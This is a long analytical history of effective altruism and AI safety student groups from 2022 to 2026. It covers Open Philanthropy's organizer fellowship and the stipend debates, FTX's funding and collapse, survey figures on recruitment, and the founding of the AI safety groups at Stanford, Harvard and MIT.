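Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded and cared about the truth, understood the group's subject well or knew what they didn't understand, had enough social skill not to put people off, and genuinely cared about the group. She added the last criterion after a reader pointed out that the list didn't require it.

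Bergal considered ambition in an organizer only a "nice-to-have". She thought that an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the subject could be riskier than a less ambitious one, because more people would hear a distorted version of the ideas. She preferred a small core of members who had serious discussions to a group that was constantly trying to attract more people. Her approach was very different from CEA's plan for Campus Centres.

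She relaxed the first two requirements for people who did only operational work, and for those whom stronger organizers in the same group wanted to work with. She also relaxed them in places far from any centre of the movement, because fewer people there had heard the ideas, a better organizer was unlikely to turn up soon, and an organizer there would have less effect on the movement's culture. The focus-university list had given such places the lowest priority, but under the fellowship an organizer in one of them could get money more easily than an equally knowledgeable one at Harvard.

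By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organizers it had assessed directly. It put the total it had recommended by April 2024 at $5,873,322, which is less than two of CEA's imagined Campus Centres would have spent in a year.

The accompanying list of places has a little over 100 universities and colleges, not counting repeats, and a few city groups. It includes 14 of the 17 focus universities. MIT, Caltech and the University of Hong Kong are missing, but their groups may still have received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded campus work through other grants. Twelve of the listed universities are Dutch, whereas the focus list had none in continental Europe. Others are in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, South Africa, Vietnam, the Philippines, Chile and Brazil.

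On average, each university received about $55,000 over about two years. One full-time organizer in the United States could cost more than that in a year. Open Philanthropy did not publish the amount for each university, so the list doesn't show whether the money was spread widely across them or whether a handful of famous universities still got most of it.

### Starting from AI risk instead of philosophy

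Claire Zabel wrote the part of the announcement that argued for groups focused on AI safety and other specific dangers. She thought most people doing longtermist work had come to it through effective altruism's philosophical reasoning. They found it compelling, knew how to explain it, and had spent years and a lot of money bringing others to the work in the same way.

Zabel doubted that they would choose this path if they were starting afresh. If someone who had never heard of effective altruism saw convincing evidence that AI might soon transform the world and could go badly wrong, they would probably just warn the people best placed to help. Teaching those people moral philosophy first would seem an oddly narrow way to recruit, since it works only on people who accept every step. For example, if half the students accept each of three arguments, only one in eight accepts all three.

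She also thought that most people did not need "fancy philosophy" to see that human extinction would be terrible and worth preventing. Many films and novels are about people trying to prevent it. Global health and farm animal welfare already depended on people with no particular commitment to effective altruism, and AI safety could do the same.

Her other reasons were more practical. Some students accepted the philosophy but wanted to learn about one field, and got little from a general group. Groups also seemed strongest when the organizers knew and cared about the subject, so a funder that supported more subjects would find more good organizers. People associated effective altruism with helping the global poor and calculating cost-effectiveness, which she thought might be unhelpful for work on AI. Paying organizers well would look less strange in an AI safety group, because students expected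 high pay in technology and the group didn't claim to be the best use of a donor's money.

The comparison with global health is imperfect. Global health had established degrees, employers and professional standards long before effective altruists took an interest in it, so a newcomer who didn't share their philosophy could still find a career in the field. AI safety had much less of this in 2022, and a student who joined a group mainly out of interest in machine learning might easily end up in an ordinary technology job.

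Zabel partly recognized the problem. Elsewhere in the announcement, she worried that money would attract people who did not share Open Philanthropy's goals, and she thought emotional commitment to those goals usually led to better results. But students can be strongly committed to preventing an AI catastrophe without being effective altruists, so the two positions are compatible.

Bergal had no results to report because few such groups existed. She gave this as a reason to fund them, since Open Philanthropy would learn more from an experiment where so little had been tried. She mentioned the Harvard AI Safety Team as one of the new efforts.

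All this appeared three months before FTX failed. Zabel was already concerned about the movement's reputation, specifically its association with poverty, donations and frugality. She also mentioned an "abundance of funding", which FTX's collapse soon reduced, but few of her arguments for AI safety groups depended on that abundance.

### The argument for higher pay

Zabel had heard many stories of promising people who were put off by low pay, some of whom went on to do things that seemed less valuable to her. She was "pretty confident" that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective, leaving aside the other risks, if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. In her example, an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

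She did not say how many hours she had in mind or what a strong group was worth. If organizers work *h* hours a year between them, the raise costs $15 × *h*. It produces one additional very strong group for every 20 groups that get it, so it breaks even when the difference between a very strong group and an average one is worth

$15 × *h* / 0.05 = $300 × *h*

The table shows the result for three amounts of time. The last column assumes that a very strong group produces eight highly engaged people a year, which was CEA's later target, and that an average group produces three.

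| Organizers' time | Hours a year | Extra pay a year | Break-even value of a very strong group | Break-even value per additional person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student, 15 hours a week for 30 weeks | 450 | $6,750 | $135,000 | $27,000 |
| Three students, 10 hours a week for 30 weeks | 900 | $13,500 | $270,000 | $54,000 |
| One full-time organizer | 2,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |

Open Philanthropy would have considered these prices low, since in its guideline for the 2020 survey it had valued keeping a recommended person in the field at $150,000 or more. If the additional members were that promising, even the full-time raise would be worth the money.

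The answer depends heavily on the 5-point improvement in the odds, for which Zabel offered no evidence. If the raise improved the odds by only 1 point, every break-even value would be five times as high, and the single student's raise would cost $135,000 per additional person. If half of the additional people would have entered the field anyway, those values would double.

The 5 points must also be a net gain, after subtracting any harm. A higher wage might attract one excellent organizer who would otherwise have taken an internship, and another who mainly wanted the money. Zabel hoped that Open Philanthropy's larger staff would let it reject most applicants who mainly wanted the money, but acknowledged that results were hard to measure and that it had limited time for checking. She did not publish its cost-effectiveness estimates, which were rough and partly confidential. She called the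 higher pay an experiment "worth trying for a few years".

### The dispute over $80,000 a year

The fellowship became national news in July 2023, when a Washington Post article carried by the Anchorage Daily News reported that an undergraduate leader's yearly pay could reach $80,000, with another $14,500 to cover health insurance and a group budget of at most $100,000. The article said that there were AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, that students on the fellowship led many of the groups, and that wealthy donors were recruiting "an army of elite college students".

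In a comment on a Forum post by Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy explained that the $80,000 was prorated. A student who took a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city might receive that much, but most grants were far smaller. At the hourly rates listed in 2024, an undergraduate who worked 10 hours a week for 30 weeks would get between $6,300 and $8,100. At Zabel's $35 an hour, working 15 hours a week for the same period would have come to less than $16,000.

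Nearly all groups also spent much less than $100,000. Gertler gave one American group's budget of about $7,500 as typical: roughly $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for services such as Zoom and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

The Post had also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI. Gertler accepted this as a fair figure for Open Philanthropy's total AI spending over eight years, if its work on effective altruism and existential risk was included. But less than 5% of that, or under $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses.

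The Post's figure was a real maximum, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a typical student's pay. Open Philanthropy was partly to blame for the confusion. Almost a year earlier, someone had asked what a "full-time equivalent" stipend meant for undergraduates, who could hardly work 40 hours a week on a group. Bergal had agreed that the website did not explain the part-time rates clearly enough and promised to change it.

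### The 2023 survey of career influences

In 2023, Open Philanthropy repeated its 2020 survey of 217 people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) reports results from 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations and promising people at the start of their careers. One open-ended question asked them to name the four most important influences on their current path, which could be anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

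| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |

In all, 60% named at least one programme or organization that Open Philanthropy was funding.

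The one person in four who named university groups can't be compared directly with the 6% to 7% of credit that Bergal and Zabel had reported for groups in 2022, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of credit. If all 329 people named four influences, they named 1,316 in total, and university groups made up about 6% of those. Groups probably seemed about as important as before, since more people named them than anything else but they were still a small part of the total.

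Bergal cautioned that Open Philanthropy had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organizations whose influence it was measuring, and that people answering a funder's survey may have been quicker to think of projects the funder supported. Open Philanthropy tried to correct for some of this when it used the data.

The survey also mostly covered influences from 2020 to 2022, so many of the groups that people credited had relied on volunteers or CEA's grants, and the fellowship was too new to have contributed much. The published results do not separate EA groups from AI safety groups or one university from another. They support funding student groups in general, but cannot show whether Open Philanthropy was right to pay more, to drop the list of universities or to encourage groups that left out the philosophy.

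Bergal added accounts from people she considered successful, chosen partly to illustrate the survey's findings. Neel Nanda, who later led research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. He credited Cambridge's EA group with giving him friends and the idea of doing something about AI in his career, but also mentioned a summer programme before university, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. Catherine Brewer, who went on to work at Open Philanthropy, thought people around her at Oxford had perhaps led her to take AI safety seriously six months sooner. Simply counting her as a recruit would credit the group with her whole career instead of those six months, though six months could still matter, particularly in a fast-moving field.

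### The return of EA groups to CEA

Open Philanthropy began to withdraw in December 2024. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced that Open Philanthropy would take no more applications from EA groups after the end of the month. CEA would fund them, as it had before 2022. Open Philanthropy would keep funding AI safety groups, which received the vast majority of the fellowship money that did not go to EA groups.

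In 2022 CEA had expected Open Philanthropy to do this better, but Rose now called Open Philanthropy an "okay home" for the programme, not an excellent one. CEA already ran retreats for EA organizers and advised them, so its staff knew the groups well. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers did not have that contact and had other things to think about. Good Ventures, its main funder, also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that took less effort, although it was not giving up on EA student groups.

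Student groups needed many small grants. According to Bergal, the team responsible for these grants gave away more than $150 million a year by 2025. The programme had recommended under $6 million in about two years, so it probably took up a much larger share of the team's time than of its budget.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

Rose also announced that new undergraduate applicants would no longer receive stipends, whatever their group was about. Groups could still get money for food, retreats and sometimes rooms, and Open Philanthropy would still fund non-students who organized full-time for groups outside effective altruism. In January 2025 Rose corrected the post to say that graduate students could still be paid. Paying them was less unusual than paying undergraduates, and they probably gave up more valuable work to organize.

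The decision drew on surveys of organizers Open Philanthropy had funded. On average, stipends had made them more motivated and, by their own account, more effective. They had also worked longer hours, and some could not have organized at all without the money. Rose described the effect as substantive but not enormous. Organizers also reported that other students often mildly or moderately disapproved of the stipends, so some organizers avoided mentioning them. Bergal had hoped in 2022 that pay would show students how much funders valued the work, but on some campuses it seems to have made students suspicious.

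Rose published no numbers from these surveys and called the decision difficult. The deciding factor was the need to use "weirdness points" wisely. Undergraduates in other kinds of student group were seldom paid, and organizers already had to explain unusual ideas about altruism or AI, so Rose did not want them to have to defend their pay as well.

Oliver Habryka, who had taught the Berkeley course in 2015, thought this was a mistake. If stipends were cost-effective, ending them to look frugal meant spending more money for the same amount of good. Organizers had been able to defend their stipends as an effective use of money, which was the kind of reasoning their club existed to teach. Now they would have the harder task of explaining that this reasoning supported paying them, but that the funder had given in because people found it odd. Habryka expected this to damage the movement's reputation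 more than the stipends had, because he thought people respect those who keep to their principles.

Zach Stein-Perlman called the argument circular. He said Open Philanthropy would be breaking its principles only if it believed that ending the stipends did less good overall, and it evidently believed the opposite after counting the effects on reputation. Habryka replied that this reasoning could justify almost anything, including telling people something false because they would act better if they believed it. He added that the plan relied on new students misunderstanding cost-effectiveness, which the club was supposed to explain to them.

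Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organizers did more, but that does not show that the extra work was worth the money. An organizer's main task was to interest other students in altruism, and being paid to do it could undermine the message. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy staff had told him university groups were among their most cost-effective grants. David T responded that reputation was a large part of what the money was meant to buy, so leaving it out of the calculation made no sense.

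David T's point seems stronger. Habryka was right that a funder shouldn't give up a good grant merely to look thrifty, but a stipend is a worse grant if it drives away the students a group wants to recruit. The surveys could not show whether stipends drove away enough of them to cancel out the organizers' longer hours, because they collected organizers' impressions of other students' opinions, and nobody had surveyed the students who stayed away.

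A commenter called Jason argued that running a group could help someone get a job in a very competitive field, and that students who needed to earn money could not afford to do it unpaid. He suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need, at the wages their university normally paid. He said Open Philanthropy could identify these students by checking whether they received need-based financial aid or had given up a paid campus job. David T had also wondered whether Open Philanthropy had considered lower or need-based stipends.

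Rose returned to the discussion in January to explain the exception for graduate students, but did not respond to Jason's proposal. Jason's concern seems justified, since the organizer surveys had found some people who could organize only if they were paid. A stipend for those students would have kept much of the benefit at a lower cost. It might also have been easier to defend on campus, although students could have been reluctant to reveal that they qualified.

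### The handover to Kairos

Open Philanthropy ran what remained of the programme for the first half of 2025. It said at the time that groups typically requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, well below the earlier upper figure of $40,000, though some larger groups needed more.

Open Philanthropy closed the programme on 22 July 2025 and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which would support them through its Pathfinder Fellowship. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy said it had wanted to move its small grants elsewhere for some time but had lacked a clear candidate for AI safety groups. It now thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record with organizers. It also said organizers had benefited from more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give.

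In 2022 Zabel warned that Open Philanthropy had fewer staff dedicated to student groups than CEA previously had, and that important projects might move more slowly without enough help. She hoped that her team would catch up or that other organizations would provide the support it could not. Other organizations eventually provided that support to EA and AI safety groups, and also took over their funding.

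The arrangements for other subjects were less clear. In its closing notice, Coefficient Giving invited organizations with full-time staff to use a general application form, but did not mention student-run groups focused on forecasting or biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy had been willing to fund since 2022.

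## FTX money on campus and its collapse, 2022 to 2024

Little of FTX's money went directly to student groups. In February 2022 the Future Fund announced that it could give away up to $1 billion that year. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments by the end of June, worth about $132 million. The EA Forum's encyclopedia gives a lower total of roughly $100 million for the fund's whole life, perhaps because the June total includes investments.

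### What the Future Fund paid for

Of the grants the fund made public, these came closest to student organizing:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | $13.9 million | General support, including conferences, student groups and online resources |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer programme for high-school students |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | Career planning for students |
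| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Work with French students and academics on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change |
| An organizer at Harvard | $30,000 | Six months' salary |
| An adviser to students | $26,000 | Support for students choosing careers |

More than 20 university students also received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

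Only the last three grants in the table clearly paid people to organize or advise university students. They total $191,000, or about 0.14% of the June total. The fund may have paid other organizers without listing them, but its 119 grants under $50,000 added up to only about $2 million.

Most of those small grants came through "regranting". The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. It checked their choices for risks and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. It kept the regrantors' names private, so a student who knew one could get money within days, while other students did not know whom to ask. The alternative was an open call, which lasted three weeks and funded 4% of more than 1,700 applications.

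It is unclear how much of CEA's $13.9 million grant went to student groups. CEA would have had to spend 42% of the grant on these groups to match the $5.9 million that Open Philanthropy had recommended through its University Organizer Fellowship by April 2024. That seems unlikely, since the grant also had to cover conferences, which are expensive. In an August 2023 reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the head of CEA's university groups team described the fellowship as the main source of pay for organizers' time. CEA offered some stipends of its own, but most paid organizers did not depend on FTX.

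CEA's parent charities later repaid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (December 2023). The British charity's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). The total also covers 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects, so it is the most that CEA could have received from FTX that year. Effective Ventures made the repayment with either FTX's own money or donations whose donors had agreed to that use, so it did not use money that others had given for student groups.

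CEA kept helping organizers after the bankruptcy. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) describes the University Group Accelerator Program and a second mentoring programme, which together had more than 100 participants in each round. CEA was also still making small grants for groups' running costs.

### The argument about free spending

People in the movement were uneasy about money well before FTX failed. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* recounts living on about $12,000 a year for several years after university, and finding it surreal to be able to apply for a salary five times as high.

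George Rosenfeld made the fullest criticism of student group spending on 12 April 2022, the day before CEA announced the end of the Campus Specialist programme. He recalled that a few years earlier people at EA meetings had felt bad about eating in expensive restaurants, whereas student groups now paid for weekly restaurant dinners and retreats. He thought most of this was probably worth the money, but he had two worries.

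One was how the spending looked. People kept asking him whether flying him across the Atlantic to a conference, or sending privileged students to a rented house for a weekend, was the best use of a charity's money. He had recently spent more time answering questions like these than defending the movement's ideas. Some of the people asking were committed members, so he feared groups were losing the students who took the ideas most seriously.

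Rosenfeld also worried that money would affect what people believed. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book, then learns that anyone who starts a longtermist group can get a salary and free travel. Such a student, he thought, would have little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organizers who were not convinced by longtermism but followed the money anyway, and had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip.

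He suggested that groups publish rough cost-benefit estimates for their retreats and dinners, book cheaper hotels and remember what else the money could do. He estimated that every $5,000 or so spent on speculative projects could have saved a life. Aaron Gertler later put a typical American group's yearly budget at $7,500, which by that estimate could have saved one or two lives.

Some readers had the opposite experience. One had found the movement's earlier frugality off-putting because people refused to pay for things that, by their own reasoning, were worthwhile. Another said job applicants more often asked why the pay was so low, if the work was so important, than why it was so high. A third pointed out that Rosenfeld's evidence was mostly anecdotes and asked for a proper survey.

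After its spring retreat, Harvard's EA group asked attendees to rate how uncomfortable the spending had made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 responses averaged 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. One person gave a 9 but praised the arrangements and wanted to be more involved, so they may have misread the scale. All the respondents had accepted a free trip, though, and Rosenfeld was at least as concerned about people who hadn't.

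The people in this argument could not easily separate FTX's money from other donors' money. Rosenfeld named Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna alongside Sam Bankman-Fried as the sources of the new wealth, and a student at a free dinner would not have known which of them had paid for it.

### Yale's office and its basement

Yale's EA group once had an office high in the Bank of America building on Church Street, overlooking the New Haven Green. About two years later, when The Yale Herald described the group, its members were meeting in a basement classroom. The student reporter used the two locations to contrast the group before and after Bankman-Fried's fall.

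The reporter did not say who had paid for the office. Yale was one of CEA's focus universities, and Open Philanthropy lists it among the places where its organizer money went, so the funding could have come from a source other than FTX. The dates do not fit the contrast very well either. The reporter's friend took the introductory fellowship in the autumn of 2022 and went to the same basement every Wednesday. That course ended in December, so it had probably been running for several weeks when FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. The group may have used classrooms for courses and the office for other things.

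The group ended its semester-long advanced course in the autumn of 2023. Asavari Saigal, a board member, said that recruitment had become harder, and was frustrated that people connected Bankman-Fried with effective altruism at all. Several people who had once been close to the movement at Yale and elsewhere refused interviews because they were distancing themselves from it. Even those who agreed to talk hesitated to call themselves effective altruists.

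Members nonetheless insisted that membership had not fallen. The group still ran its introductory fellowship every semester and summer, and still held retreats and weekly dinners. Recruitment could have become harder without membership falling if organizers worked harder to find the same number of people. But there are no attendance figures to support either claim, and a group can drop an advanced course because one capable student graduates. The Yale account describes what the scandal was like for those who stayed, but it is weak evidence of how many left.

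### Numbers before and after the bankruptcy

The best figures on students come from the Netherlands. James Herbert gave them in February 2024 in reply to the Forum question *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* They appear below with some figures for the wider movement.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students finishing a Dutch introductory fellowship | About 291 in 2022 | About 212 in 2023 |
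| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Higher than a year earlier in every month until December 2022 | 10% to 20% below 2022 levels during 2023 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 level | About 70% fewer in 2023 |
| Subscribers to the EA newsletter | Gained 289 a month | Lost 153 a month |

The Dutch total fell by 27%. Herbert had heard from organizers that there was much less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety. His figures exclude AI safety courses, so some students may have taken those instead. Two years of data are also too few to show whether 2022 was an unusually good year. The before-and-after comparison is at least fairly clean, because students who finished a course in 2022 had almost certainly started it before the bankruptcy.

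The person who asked the question thought groups in Sydney had struggled largely because fewer students came to campus after the pandemic. A new organizer elsewhere reported that one of about 200 visitors at a clubs fair was hostile. Another student club had also pulled out of a joint event after its members raised concerns about EA, but the club didn't say what the concerns were.

The donor figures change more sharply around the time of FTX's collapse. Year-on-year growth in the number of EA Funds donors ended in December 2022, the first full month afterwards. But few undergraduates give much money, and 2022 was a high baseline because Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought the movement a lot of publicity that summer. 80,000 Hours, which had a large outreach team, reported a dip in some of its figures in early 2023 but no lasting fall.

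Surveys found that most students had not connected effective altruism with FTX, mainly because they had not heard of effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports a campus survey that the research organization Rethink Priorities commissioned between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 students who had encountered EA, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. In May 2023, CEA also asked organizers how worried they were about their group's image on campus. Their answers averaged 3.8 out of 10. Only two organizers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

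The survey question measured what came to mind first, so a student who thought less of EA because of FTX could still have answered that it was about giving to charity. The survey also began just as the scandal broke, almost a year before Bankman-Fried's trial. Still, the wider public did not learn much about the movement in that year. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* puts awareness in the United States at 1% to 3%, with no dramatic rise between May 2022 and October 2023.

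Existing members were more affected. In a December 2022 survey, 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA. *Updates on community health survey results* reports that trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy later fell slightly further, and that 46% of respondents wanted the movement to change more than it had.

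This difference mattered for student groups. Organizers could recruit first-year students who had never heard of Bankman-Fried, but they needed older members, who had followed the whole affair, to teach the courses.

### The Columbia critique

In August 2023, a former president of Columbia's EA group who had resigned and left the movement published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. It criticized how groups persuade people.

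His own case closely resembles that of Rosenfeld's imaginary student. Three months after joining, he flew to San Francisco for an EA Global conference and a retreat for longtermist organizers. Almost everyone he met there told him AI safety was the most important problem. He went home believing it, but several months later decided he had been "duped".

Dave thought retreats had this effect because newcomers are far from home, want to fit in and have no time to check what confident people tell them. Even if they check later, they start out unusually convinced. The introductory fellowship worked more slowly, through selection. It covered charity and animals in the early weeks, then human extinction, longtermism and AI. Students who weren't interested in the later topics tended to drop out, and those who stayed taught the next class, so each year's group was more uniform than the last.

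He also objected to his pay, which he called "outrageous". He said it had not made him work harder and that most organizers came from wealthy families. He proposed paying only organizers with financial need, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

Several commenters disputed his evidence. At the end of one course he had asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, although neither had a background in AI, and he took this as a sign that something had gone wrong. One commenter replied that two out of five was hardly groupthink. Another asked whether people also needed a degree in climate science before they could worry most about climate change. An organizer from Waterloo, in Canada, thought the post was really about Columbia. The organizer said the Waterloo group ran no introductory fellowships, paid nobody and supported students' projects whether or not the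 students identified with EA.

Other commenters recognized the description. One had helped restart a group at another university and left for much the same reason, feeling certain that CEA would fund anyone who claimed to prioritize AI safety. Another thought the effect could be unconscious, since an organizer who believes that funders prefer AI safety may start promoting it, then come to believe in it because that is more comfortable than pretending. One organizer reported the opposite of Dave's experience with pay, at least doubling the time they spent on the group after receiving a stipend.

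CEA's head of university groups took the criticism seriously and apologized for Dave's experience at one of its events. She said the most common reason for refusing to support a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She defended retreats, saying they gave students time to think about large questions, but advised people to keep friends outside the movement who could challenge them.

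Critics of the sample of five dismissed the selection argument too easily. According to that argument, opinions will converge even if every facilitator is fair, because people who disagree can leave. The Waterloo group avoided this problem because it had no course to select people. But opinions would also converge if the case for AI safety were good and students found it convincing, so uniform opinions alone cannot show that a group has manipulated anyone.

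MacAskill's reply was about the movement as a whole. He worried that AI safety would "end up eating EA", and his best guess was that AI safety should become a separate movement, as global health and animal welfare already were. EA could then go back to asking how to do the most good without everyone expecting the same answer. One reader feared that separation would leave both sides less intellectually diverse. Another thought it would be perverse to push out people who had reached AI safety through EA's own principles.

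Claire Zabel had wanted separate AI safety groups in order to reach more students, but MacAskill's reason was to protect effective altruism. His argument did not involve FTX.

### Open Philanthropy, FTX and ChatGPT

Three events in 2022 could each have moved students from EA groups towards AI safety groups. By August, Open Philanthropy was offering to pay AI safety organizers. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

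FTX's collapse did not start the turn to AI safety, because Stanford's AI safety group and Open Philanthropy's offer both came first. A shortage of money is also a poor explanation for what followed, because FTX had funded AI safety too. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 76 grants for AI and 61 for effective altruism, and its regrantors had made 60 for AI and 41 for effective altruism. FTX's bankruptcy took money from both causes, while the funder that paid most organizers kept operating.

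The FTX scandal explains the loss of trust and the fall in donors much better than ChatGPT does. Members said in surveys that the scandal had changed their minds, and the number of donors began to fall within weeks. ChatGPT gave people no obvious reason to distrust the movement's leaders or stop giving to charity.

The Dutch figures cannot separate the two explanations, because they are yearly totals, the events were 19 days apart, and both would have reduced the number of students who chose an introductory EA course in 2023. The total number of students in EA and AI safety courses should have fallen if students avoided EA because of Bankman-Fried, but stayed level or risen if they had become more interested in AI. Herbert's remark about strong interest in AI safety points towards the second explanation, but he gave no numbers for those courses. Figures for each term, from universities with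 both EA and AI safety groups, would be a better test.

The causes probably also reinforced each other. In early 2023, a student could read about AI in the news every day and had a new reason to avoid the effective altruism name. Either of these might have led the student to an AI safety group, if the campus had one.

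## AI safety groups at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech, 2022 to 2026

Most AI safety groups grew out of EA groups and kept their introductory talks, weekly courses, one-to-one meetings and retreats, but changed who they invited, what newcomers read and where members went next.

### From the first email to a job

AI safety groups look for students interested in computers or policy, whether or not they have thought much about doing good. At Harvard and MIT, organizers advertised on the mailing lists and course websites of advanced computer science and maths classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem that also happened to be important, as they explained around the start of December 2022 in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

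The introductory course is usually a version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, put together in January 2021. *AI Safety University Groups*, a 2022 guide for new organizers, describes the standard format. Four to six students meet a discussion leader for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. They begin with how machine learning works and why a very capable system could be dangerous, then study possible solutions such as "scalable oversight", which means supervising an AI on tasks that people can't easily check. A parallel course covers policy.

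Students who finish can join a research project, read new papers together or practise machine learning, often with exercises from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. Organizers meet the most promising students individually and refer them to outside research programmes such as SPAR and MATS, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors. Some then take jobs at AI companies, research institutes or government bodies.

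An AI safety group has already chosen its problem and can say so in its first email, whereas an EA group tells newcomers that it will help them work out which problem matters most. The former president of Columbia's EA group had complained that an apparently open course steered students towards AI. That complaint applies much less to a group with AI in its name.

### Stanford

Stanford had a faculty initiative and a student group. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, developed a first-year class on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI.

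Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $250,000 in December 2019 to expand this teaching. It added a two-year grant of $1.5 million in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The second grant paid for student fellowships, research, careers help, speakers and faculty support. Claire Zabel investigated both grants. The initiative later received another $630,000 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 to a partner organization for the initiative's summer fellowships. These four grants total $2.78 million. Only part of that money concerned AI, but Open Philanthropy was paying for teaching about AI risk at Stanford almost three years before FTX failed.

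Stanford AI Alignment, a student group, began in spring 2022 as an offshoot of Stanford's EA group. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to do what people want, though the group also covered policy. The EA group had been holding more events about AI. When the speaker at its Monday dinners worked on AI, new people came, including some who had decided against the introductory EA fellowship. But members who became convinced that AI was the most pressing problem often had no idea what to do about it, and others complained that the group seemed to be only about AI. A separate group could help with all of this, and would let the EA group go back to comparing causes.

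Gabriel Mukobi published a plan for the new group that summer. Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life*, credited many of the ideas to Michael Chen at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies at Harvard. He pictured the group as a tree:

- **Soil:** The group invites as many students as possible to an introductory session with free food and books.
- **Roots:** Those who are interested take a reading course, and many discover that the subject isn't for them.
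- **Trunk:** Promising graduates of the course become "Core Members", who get regular one-to-one meetings, shared working sessions and help finding a job.
- **Branches:** Former members in the field return as mentors and speakers.

Mukobi estimated that an organizer could do the job in ten hours a week: four hours leading two reading groups of eight students, two and a half hours on five one-to-one meetings, and three and a half hours on an event. Four such organizers could support 64 students in the course and 20 Core Members. Each week, a student in the course would therefore take up 15 minutes of an organizer's time and a Core Member half an hour, not counting the shared events. He advised newer communities against trying this without an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers.

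One objection was that the field needed a few exceptional people, not many good ones. Mukobi replied that a group that reaches more students will also reach more of the exceptional ones. CEA had argued for a short list of universities on the grounds that a few people have most of the impact. Mukobi used the same belief to argue for inviting nearly everyone at one of those universities. He acknowledged that his reply works only if some exceptional students would never find the field on their own.

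Another danger was that students would learn about powerful AI and then go on to build it. Mukobi planned to select students who cared about safety before offering them training. He also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if half the graduates ended up making AI more capable, because far fewer people worked on safety. If 900 people worked on making AI more capable and 100 on making it safe, a group that added ten to each side would increase the first by about 1% and the second by 10%. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra 1% would do.

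By July 2023, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions, according to the Anchorage Daily News. The seminar counted for course credit. A hundred completions in the first year or so is roughly the scale Mukobi had imagined. But his main measure of success was the number of students who took up AI safety careers because of the group, which the article does not include. In June 2023 Mukobi called the first year "quite successful" and said the group had departed significantly from the plan, so its results are a poor test of the tree.

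### Harvard and MIT

Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022. Early readers of *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* liked that the team focused on research instead of pure community building. That autumn, the group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students, who read papers together weekly, grew into two large organizations, the Harvard team and MIT AI Alignment.

Their joint introductory course attracted more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 in 13 weekly groups. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on the subject, and most were doctoral students. The organizers lengthened the course to ten weeks of two-hour meetings so that students could read during the meetings, and thought this led to much better discussions. About 60 participants, or 46%, were still attending near the end of term.

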